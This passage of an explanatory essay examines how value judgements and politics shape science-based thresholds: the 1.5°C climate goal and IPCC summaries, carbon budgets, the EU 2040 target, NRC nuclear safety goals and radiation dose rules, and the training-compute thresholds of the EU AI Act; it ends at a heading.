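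NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes a history of the target, which concluded that policymakers treated 2°C as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political issue. This resembles the unintentional form of Wagner's science charade.

### How small island states obtained 1.5°C

2°C was too high for low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands. The Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates for about 40 of them, pressed for 1.5°C at Copenhagen in 2009. Governments did not adopt that target, but they promised to review the goal by 2015 and consider 1.5°C.

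For the review, government delegates questioned scientists at meetings between 2013 and 2015. The final report rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C and called less warming "preferable", without naming 1.5°C as the safe level. By then, according to Knutti and colleagues, more than 100 countries supported a 1.5°C target.

At the Paris conference in December 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought many of these countries together with the EU and the United States in a "High Ambition Coalition". The Paris Agreement commits governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In the same package, the islands accepted a clause the United States had insisted on, under which the agreement's article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

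Governments then asked the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean. The report appeared in October 2018, almost three years after they had adopted the goal, and projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Setting the target first does not discredit it, because the choice depended partly on how much weight to give the losses of island states, which no report could have settled. The island states argued that warming that larger countries might tolerate could make theirs uninhabitable.

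### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC, the model for several proposed scientific panels on AI, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments control the beginning and end of the assessment process.

1. Governments decide to commission a report. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments amend and approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, makes the selection.
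3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments both review the second draft, and the authors must respond to every comment.
4. The authors write a final draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments send written comments on the summary.
5. Delegates meet for about a week and approve the summary line by line. They decide by consensus, so a single determined government can hold up a sentence. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.
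6. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it line by line.

IPCC authors have to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy. They may write that staying below a certain temperature requires emissions to fall by a certain amount, but not that governments should make those cuts. This is close to the division of labour that Betz wanted. Under this rule, the IPCC could report high risks above 2°C and describe the ethical questions, but could not defend 2°C as a target.

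### What governments cut, and what they delay

In April 2014 government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. Charts in the draft grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which included China. The 1992 convention instead gives heavier duties to a fixed list of industrialised countries. Several developing countries feared that the new grouping would weaken their position in the coming Paris negotiations. The delegates removed the charts and the accompanying text from the summary, but both stayed in the full report.

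The delegates editing the summary also cut almost 75 per cent of the section on international cooperation, according to an open letter by Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject. He saw a conflict of interest, since many of the delegates also represented their countries in the climate negotiations.

However, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the report, argued in *Science* that how to group countries is itself a politically significant choice, so politicians had not simply interfered with neutral facts. Grouping countries by current income draws attention to where emissions are growing, while grouping them by the convention's list draws attention to who caused most of the earlier warming. The scientists could have shown both, but the consensus rule led to a summary with neither chart, so ministers who read only the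 summary learned less than the scientists knew.

Governments also control the timetable. The seventh assessment will consist of three reports, on physical science, impacts and mitigation. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish them. They disagree over whether all three should be ready for the second "global stocktake", which reviews the world's progress under the Paris Agreement and ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in favour of publishing the impacts and mitigation reports afterwards.

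Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the case for waiting, which is that meeting the deadline would leave authors less than three years and that arranging the science around a negotiation would politicise it. Some governments also want more time to review the drafts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)*. But Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, warned that without the IPCC's reports, the stocktake would be open to material that had not gone through the same review or won all governments' agreement.

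Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that in early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable for the reports until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. By his estimate, it is now too late to meet that date. Governments can help delay the scientists' conclusions until after a decision even if they can't change them, so neither side has had to dispute a scientific finding.

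### Which column of the carbon budget to use

Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted since the industrial revolution. A temperature limit therefore implies a maximum total, called a carbon budget. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Because of this uncertainty, the IPCC gives several budgets, each with a different chance of keeping warming within the limit.

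The figures below come from a table in its sixth assessment. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change reprinted the table in *Scientific advice for the determination of an EU-wide 2040 climate target* (2023). The last two columns are based on the assumption that the world keeps emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year, close to its recent rate.

| Chance of staying under 1.5°C | Budget from the start of 2020 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years of emissions | When the budget runs out |
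|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 12.5 | Mid-2032 |
| 67% | 400 | 10 | End of 2029 |
| 83% | 300 | 7.5 | Mid-2027 |

By the end of 2026 the world will have used about 280 billion tonnes of its carbon budget. That leaves some 20 billion tonnes, or six months of emissions, for an 83 per cent chance of meeting the 1.5°C target, and 220 billion tonnes, or five and a half years, for a 50 per cent chance. Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about how much risk of missing the target is acceptable, which is a value choice.

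This is nearly the arrangement Jeffrey wanted, but the people with the authority to choose a probability have not done so. The Paris Agreement does not attach a probability to 1.5°C or define "well below" 2°C. CICERO, a climate research institute in Oslo, suggested that this ambiguity suits policymakers who may need room to miss their promises. Analysts therefore have to pick a probability themselves, and 50 and 66 per cent are both common conventions. The EU's advisers used the 50 per cent budget to work out Europe's share, while Knutti and colleagues used a 66 per cent chance when they discussed 2°C.

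Other greenhouse gases, such as methane from farms and gas wells, also affect the budgets. Depending on how far these emissions fall, each budget could be 220 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the difference between the 50 and 83 per cent budgets. Part of this uncertainty is about how people will behave, which is one of Weinberg's examples of a trans-scientific question.

### An expert board that recommends a number

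Unlike the IPCC, which offers several carbon budgets to choose from, the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change recommends a target. The EU's Climate Law of 2021 created this board of 15 independent scientists and requires the European Commission to consider its advice when proposing a target for 2040. The board's chair, Ottmar Edenhofer, had co-chaired the IPCC group whose summary governments cut in Berlin.

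The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change began by explaining its method in *Setting climate targets based on scientific evidence and EU values* (2023), which calls value judgements "an unavoidable element of proposing climate targets". The board advised the Commission to disclose its own value judgements and base them on the principles of EU law, but acknowledged that the Commission might apply those principles differently from the board.

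Five months later it published its recommendation. It had collected more than 1,000 possible paths for EU emissions and kept 36 that gave at least a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, matched existing EU targets and raised no serious doubts about feasibility. It then examined environmental risks, such as heavy reliance on burning plant matter for energy, and how fast companies would have to build solar, wind and hydrogen plants. Allowing for both, it concluded that the EU could cut its emissions by 88 to 92 per cent from their 1990 level by 2040. A cut of 95 per cent was possible if the EU could build clean energy faster.

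Next the board considered fairness. If everyone in the world had an equal share of the 500 billion tonnes, the EU would get 20 to 25 billion. Under some other principles, such as counting past emissions or ability to pay, it had already used up its share. Even with the deepest feasible cuts, the EU would emit more than the most generous of these allowances. The board therefore raised the bottom of its range from 88 to 90 per cent and explained in its report that the reason was ethical. It recommended that the EU cut its domestic emissions by 90 to 95 per cent and help reduce emissions elsewhere.

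### What the politicians changed

In February 2024 the Commission recommended 90 per cent, the lowest figure in the range given by the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change. When it proposed the law in July 2025, it added international carbon credits, which let the EU pay for reductions in other countries and count them as its own. A month earlier the board had advised against this in *Staying the course on climate action essential to EU security and competitiveness*, because credits could divert investment from Europe and might not represent real reductions. The board wanted the EU to support cuts abroad in addition to meeting its full target at home.

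| | Board's advice | Commission's proposal, July 2025 | Law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 2040, compared with 1990 | 90–95% | 90% | 90% |
| Part that credits can cover | None | Up to 3 points | Up to 5 points |
| Minimum cut inside the EU | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| Most the EU may still emit in 2040 (1990 = 100) | 10 | 13 | 15 |

Credits allow the EU to cut its own emissions by 85 per cent instead of 90, so it can emit 50 per cent more in 2040 than it could without them.

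National environment ministers negotiated for a day and a night in November 2025 before agreeing on 5 per cent (Torbidoni, 2025, *Climate, EU countries agree on 2040 target after a day and night*). Argus Media reported that Poland had wanted 10 per cent, Hungary had wanted credits to count before 2036, and France said it had proposed 5 per cent as a compromise. Neither account suggests that anyone derived the figure from a model.

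Ministers also postponed a carbon price on fuel for buildings and road transport by a year, to 2028. Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic still rejected the final deal, while Belgium and Bulgaria abstained, according to Agence Europe's *2040 target*. The European Parliament approved it in February 2026 by 413 votes to 226, with 12 abstentions, according to its *Framework for achieving climate neutrality* (2026).

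The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows credits from 2036 and leaves room for further bargaining. The Commission must report on progress every two years, starting in March 2027, and may propose changes to the law. If forests and soils absorb much less carbon than expected, it can propose adjusting the 2040 target to match. The law lists the latest scientific evidence, including the reports of the IPCC and the board, seventh among 20 matters for the Commission to reflect in later climate legislation. Others include energy security and the costs of inaction.

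In *2040 climate target a key milestone*, the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change welcomed the 90 per cent target but warned that credits could weaken domestic cuts and endanger the EU's goal of net zero emissions by 2050.

### Whether experts should recommend targets

Supporters of the board say its advice makes politicians more accountable. Encompass' *2040 climate target when scientific advice drives the political debate* describes it as the first formal, public advice from an appointed scientific committee on an EU climate target. E3G's *EU Commission gets unprecedented scientific advice for its 2040 climate target* describes it as a way to hold policymakers to account. Later events partly support this claim. The headline figure stayed within the board's range through two years of bargaining, though other pressures may have helped, and anyone could see that 85 per cent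 was below the range. Such a comparison is impossible with the IPCC, whose rule against prescribing policy prevents it from recommending a target.

One objection is that the board's number combines its scientific findings with its views on fairness and feasibility. A Polish minister could accept all 36 scenarios and still think richer countries should make more of the cuts. The board disclosed its value judgements in 2023, but its 2025 press release called the range "scientifically robust" without mentioning that fairness had helped to set the lower end. The science alone gave 88 per cent, so the 87 per cent in the Commission's proposal was only slightly below what the board had judged feasible.

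Others think experts and diplomats have been setting the wrong kind of target. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told National Geographic in 2014 that the 2°C goal was "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance". He and Charles Kennel wanted to replace it with several indicators. In their follow-up, *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), they called for indicators based on what governments and companies can deliver. Knutti and colleagues still preferred global temperature, because scientists can measure it well and its link to total CO2 emissions is simple. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government can adopt a temperature goal and judge its own performance by something it controls, such as how many coal plants it has closed.

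Advisers who work towards a politically chosen target may also feel pressure to keep it looking achievable. The German political scientist Oliver Geden argued in *Nature* in 2015 that climate economists had kept 2°C looking achievable by assuming that future technology would remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air. As a precaution, the EU's board discarded scenarios that looked infeasible and flagged those that relied heavily on carbon removal. But it took the 1.5°C goal itself from the Paris Agreement and EU law, so its advice could show how Europe might contribute to that goal but not that the rest of the world would do its part.

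## Nuclear power: how safe is safe enough

In American nuclear regulation, different people write different layers of the rules, from the thickness of a steel vessel to the risk of death that a plant may add for people living nearby. The EU's climate advisers and politicians, by contrast, argued over a single number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed America's civilian reactors since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission.

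### Who writes which rules

| Layer | Typical question | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering codes | How thick must a reactor vessel be? | Committees of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and similar bodies | Binding once the NRC's regulations refer to them |
| Design and licensing rules | What must a company show before it may run a reactor? | NRC staff, with the commissioners' approval | Binding |
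| Safety goals | How much risk may a plant add to its neighbours' lives? | The NRC's five commissioners | Not binding, but they guide the staff |

Most members of the ASME committees are volunteers from manufacturers, power companies, insurers and consultancies, though some regulators also take part. The NRC's regulations refer to a particular edition of the committees' code, and this "incorporation by reference" gives the text the force of law. Later changes to the code aren't binding until the NRC adopts the new edition, and the agency can attach conditions to parts it dislikes.

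Other private texts become law in the same way. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule that would incorporate the American Nuclear Society's methods for calculating radiation doses and those of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. Anyone can read the ICRP's documents free online, but people who want their own copy of the American Nuclear Society's standard have to buy it.

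Engineering codes contain value choices too. For the most important reactor vessels, ASME generally limits the ordinary stress in the steel to a third of what would break it. Tests establish the breaking point, but not whether the margin should be two, three or four. Weinberg wrote that engineers deal with uncertainty by overdesigning, and that how much they overdesign depends largely on their budget. Few outsiders dispute these margins, probably because everyone involved wants to keep the vessel from bursting.

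Congress gives the NRC its instructions for the middle layer, often in broad terms. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the agency to define it. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a new licensing framework for advanced reactors by the end of 2027, and the agency finished it in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

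The commissioners responsible for the top layer are political appointees. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Early regulators mostly asked whether a plant could withstand a fixed list of accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment asks how often things will go wrong and how bad the results will be. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Here is a very small one, with invented numbers, for a reactor that overheats only if all three of these things happen:

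- The plant loses power from the grid: 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years.
- Both backup diesel generators fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- A steam-driven cooling pump also fails: 0.05.

Multiplying the three gives 0.000001, or one accident in a million years of operation. But multiplying is correct only if the faults are independent. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as dirty fuel or a flood. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, and the estimate for the whole accident rises almost sixfold. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

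The NRC published the first full-scale assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the reviewers endorsed the method but not the numbers. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The data were thin, and the study team had no good way to quantify human error or failures with a common cause. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

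Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The Rasmussen team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident therefore improved the method's reputation, although the study's probabilities were still just as uncertain.

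Weinberg had identified two deeper problems in 1972. First, nobody can check a very low probability by observation. Analysts were calculating accident rates of around one in 10 million reactor-years, and testing such a figure would require running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, if the figure were correct, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident. The world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years.

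That is enough for a rough check on less extreme estimates. Accidents have destroyed or badly damaged at least five cores at power stations (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate estimated in the 1975 study. But the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design from the American reactors Rasmussen's team examined, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the comparison doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

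Weinberg's second problem was that no one can prove the analysts have listed every way a plant could fail. A fault tree includes only the failures they have thought of, and better data on pumps and valves will not reveal the ones they missed.

The results can also change greatly when analysts revise their assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group often critical of the NRC, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and a shared Westinghouse design. It reported that analysts first calculated an accident to be about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but that the ratio fell to two after recalculation. The plants' risks could differ because of their sites or backup equipment, but a sixfold revision suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysis. Risk assessments are more reliable for finding the weakest parts of a particular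 plant, because many of the errors affect every part in a similar way.

### The 1986 safety goals

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island prompted the NRC to state how safe a plant should be. In 1986 the commissioners adopted two general goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. They also set two numerical objectives, which the NRC uses to judge whether a plant meets the general goals:

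- For an average person close to a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

At the time, about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit, 0.1 per cent of that, is five in 10 million. About two in 1,000 died of cancer, which gives a limit of two in a million. The NRC averages the accident risk over people within a mile of the site and the cancer risk over people within ten miles. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, about 200 of them will die of cancer each year anyway, and the limit allows the plant to add an average of one death every five years.

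Plant engineers can't design directly for a number of cancers, so the NRC's staff worked backwards to limits on events inside the plant. Serious core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large release of radioactive material, early enough to reach people before they can leave, should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. Suppose such a release would give the average person within a mile a 3 per cent chance of dying soon afterwards. The yearly risk is then 0.00001 × 0.03, or three in 10 million, which is under the limit of five in 10 million. This estimate depends on the weather, how quickly people evacuate and what the analysts assume about both.

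The staff use these limits to judge changes that owners propose at existing plants. They treat an increase of less than one in a million in the yearly chance of core damage as very small, and they don't normally consider a change that would add more than one in 100,000. The safety goals also influence the analyses that determine whether the NRC can make owners pay for improvements, but Travers (2001) reminded the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the goals are not a regulation.

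In the 1990s the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, wanted to make the limit on core damage a safety goal in its own right. An accident like Three Mile Island can be a disaster for a company and frighten a region without killing anyone, so goals based only on deaths largely leave it out. Callan (1998) asked the commissioners to approve work on this and other changes in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*. Three years later Travers, his successor as head of the staff, recommended a revised text, but the 1986 statement remained in place.

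### Why 0.1 per cent

Statistics show how many people die in accidents and of cancer, but not whether a nuclear plant should be allowed to add 0.1 per cent to those risks rather than 1 per cent or nothing. That depends on how much danger people should have to accept in exchange for electricity. The NRC acknowledged this in its draft statement, which it described as the Commission's "preliminary views on the acceptable level of risks" and on the trade-off between safety and cost.

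The commissioners also consulted for years before deciding. The NRC's history of the goals includes proposals from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, and from the reactor manufacturer General Atomic. The agency held workshops, invited public comments and issued a trial version in 1983, which its staff evaluated for two years. Many industry commenters wanted a looser limit of 1 per cent, but the commissioners kept 0.1 per cent. So identifiable political appointees chose the number, though experts and interested parties helped to shape it.

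The formula contains other value choices that are easier to miss. Because it ties the permitted risk to existing risks, a country with twice as much cancer could allow its reactors to cause twice as many cancers. It also uses averages, so some people may face a risk above the limit. And it counts only deaths, so neither numerical objective limits how many people an accident can displace. The Fukushima accident caused no prompt radiation deaths among the public, but well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

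Other regulators have chosen very different numbers. A risk of two in a million a year adds up to 140 in a million over a 70-year life. This is 140 times the one-in-a-million target that American agencies often use for carcinogens, but about a seventieth of the risk that OSHA estimated for workers at its benzene limit. People may reasonably accept more risk from a job than from a neighbouring power station, but nobody derived the three figures from a common principle.

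### How low is low enough for radiation

The safety goals mostly matter for accidents. For routine exposure, the NRC relies on dose limits, which raise the problem of Weinberg's 8 billion mice again. Workers may receive up to 5 rem a year, and members of the public up to 0.1 rem (100 millirems) on top of background radiation. When the agency last overhauled the limits, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established what happens at very low doses. It adopted the linear no-threshold assumption "as a policy matter" because there was no convincing evidence for a threshold.

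If every dose carries some risk, staying under a limit is not enough. Since the 1970s, American operators have therefore also had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If an operator can cheaply halve a dose that is already legal, it should do so.

In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg used the term "regulator's dilemma" for cases like this, where the law requires a rule on a trans-scientific question. Philosophers have disagreed about how much of the answer comes from values. In *Biological effects of low level radiation*, Longino (1989) examined how evidence interacts with outside interests and values in the dispute between linear and quadratic dose-response curves. She focused on quantitative estimates, where the choice of curve matters most.

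Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Radiobiological Hormesis, Methodological Value Judgments, and Metascience*, discussed the more radical claim that doses below about 20 rads (roughly 20 rem) are harmless or even beneficial. Such benefits are called hormesis. She wrote that most representatives of the US Defense and Energy departments, the French government and the nuclear industry found the claim plausible, while most people in medicine and public health did not. A great deal of money depended on the answer, including compensation for some 400,000 veterans exposed to atomic tests.

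Shrader-Frechette thought that criticism of methods could narrow the dispute, even if employers influenced the scientists' conclusions. For example, some studies compared nuclear workers with the general population, which makes radiation look safer than it is because people who are fit to work are healthier than average. One team claimed a benefit after studying 28 organisms, and another irradiated chicken blood in a laboratory for a four-day experiment. Research on about 40,000 people with doses under 20 rem found neither a benefit nor a safe threshold. Nearly all her examples count against hormesis, although small samples and poor controls can also produce false alarms. They still show that some judgements about method are better than others, whatever the politics of the people who make them.

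### The 2025 order and the NRC's answer

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It told the NRC to "reconsider reliance" on both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the order, the two "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people from doses below natural levels (quoted in Zhang (2026), *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The complaint about irrational results is about how much risk is acceptable.

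In its answer, published in July 2026, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected relying only on fixed limits, which would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The NRC cited a 2020 analysis that put any such threshold at no more than 1 rem. Workers may receive 5 rem a year, so a limit based on a threshold might have been stricter than the existing one.

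Having kept the model, the agency proposed to drop ALARA.

| | Existing rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' limit | 5 rem a year | The same, but up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
| Public limit | 100 millirems a year | The same, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Specific precautions at specific doses |
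| Level for radioactive releases | 10 millirems a year | 25 millirems a year |

Workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, for example, and those who might receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. Operators could ignore projected public doses below 25 millirems and use a cost-benefit analysis for doses above that. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC estimates that raising the level for releases from 10 to 25 millirems would increase fatal cancers over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people.

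The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost (one person-rem is one person receiving 1 rem, or ten people receiving 0.1 rem each). A shield that cost $50,000 and prevented 5 person-rem of exposure would cost $10,000 per person-rem, so the operator could leave it out. The NRC also calculates that 100 millirems a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 20 to 20.35 per cent. Over 70 years that is 7 rem, so each person-rem adds a risk of about five in 10,000 of a fatal cancer. Dividing $5,200 by that risk gives roughly $10 million per death avoided. The agency presents its new approach as more objective than ALARA, and it is easier to enforce. But what counts as "reasonable" now depends on how much money a human life is worth, which radiation studies cannot determine.

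### What each side says

Supporters of the change say that operators stopped weighing costs. The health physicist Emily Caffrey said that people "just drove doses as low as possible" and the word "reasonable" got lost (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The NRC reports that companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than the agency's benchmark would require. It argues that excessive caution may do more harm than the radiation by holding back nuclear energy. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

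The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) objects that the NRC confirmed the science but abandoned the principle that follows from it. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, UCS maintains that there is no safe level of exposure. UCS is right that the evidence did not force the change. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that the principle required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. The agency still accepts that explanation but now thinks operators and inspectors have not followed it in practice. However, ALARA does not follow from the linear model alone, because someone can believe that every dose carries a risk and also think that some risks are too small to spend money on.

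The epidemiologist David Richardson told Pappas that, according to the linear model, receiving 5 rem every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. That is 200 extra cancers per 1,000 workers, while OSHA treats one death per 1,000 as a significant risk. Richardson's comparison is a criticism of the old limit, which the proposal does not raise. It matters now because ALARA gave employers a separate duty to keep doses well under that limit.

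Much therefore depends on whether doses would rise without ALARA. The NRC does not expect large changes at existing plants, which may keep their current programmes. If they do, the gains would be small. The agency estimates that the industry would save only $9.5 million a year, or about $10.5 million including savings for federal and state regulators. At $5,200 per person-rem, a nationwide increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who thinks the industry has misinterpreted ALARA, told Nuclear News that workers might also demand higher pay if their doses went up. The proposal could still matter more for companies designing small new reactors, which Nieh expects to move faster under clearer rules.

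Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports the graded approach but not all of its numbers. She would give workers individual monitors at 0.1 rem instead of 0.5, and she doubts that regulators can let people exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. She also suspects that some of the changes replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

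### Where the decision stood in late 2026

Public comments closed on 31 August. According to the American Institute of Physics, speakers at a spring meeting had said the final rules would come in November, but the NRC had apparently not issued a final radiation rule by early December. The Energy Department had already removed ALARA from the regulations for its own reactors in 2025, without a public rulemaking.

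Another executive order put the NRC's rules under the same White House review as those of ordinary departments. The NRC (2026) told state radiation officials in a letter that this affects how and when it consults outsiders. The five commissioners still vote, but they have less independence than the commissioners who chose 0.1 per cent in 1986.

In November a new rule also narrowed the focus of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The change is meant to help the agency meet the licensing deadlines in the 2025 order (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed it. The rule may well save experts from reviewing routine applications, but somebody now has to decide which designs are novel enough for them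 to examine.

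## Compute thresholds: which AI models the rules cover

Like the NRC, AI regulators have to choose what to examine closely, because there are too few skilled people to examine every model thoroughly. The EU, California and New York all start with a compute threshold, which places extra duties on developers who use more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York.

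Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose models fall below the compute threshold mainly have to document them and respect copyright. Companies with models above it must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

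### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

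High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This makes the standard relative, so a model that qualifies may stop qualifying once others overtake it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political agreement, raises the problem that the standard may also exclude harms that weaker models cause just as easily.

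The negotiators kept changing which harms would count. A draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights. The agreement reached ten days later included fundamental rights but required both wide reach and harmful effects, while the final law requires only one of the two.

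Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore treats it as having systemic risk.

### How a model enters or leaves the category

A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold or the company knows that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company can then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as a systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the company, as it was on Weinberg's reactor builders.

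The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the quality of the training data, and how autonomously the model can act. A company can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

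The negotiators bargained over who could change the threshold as well as over its value. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. The November draft had provided for an implementing act, a procedure that gives national governments more influence while the Commission is preparing a decision. The governments' negotiators preferred that procedure throughout the Act but expected to give way to Parliament on some points.

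### Counting the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Two of these operations go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to improve the prediction. This gives a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

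- A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It is below the EU's line.
- A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It is above the line.

The second model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, compared this estimate with a more detailed calculation and found that they differed by only about 6 per cent.

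Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of that speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would pass the EU's threshold after about 18 days and finish training in 67. The European Commission (2025) included both methods in its guidelines for companies. When outsiders have to guess some of the details, the two results can differ by a factor of two, enough to put the 70-billion-parameter model on the wrong side of the threshold.

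Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. The Act includes those used to fine-tune a model and to generate artificial training data. A 2025 industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, proposed excluding the artificial data because developers discard much of it before training. It also warned that a company with a model just below the threshold might avoid a small safety modification that would push the model over it. Erben and colleagues recommended counting every operation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, unless there is a clear reason for an exception. They expected any definition to encourage developers to design around it.

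### How 10^26 became 10^25

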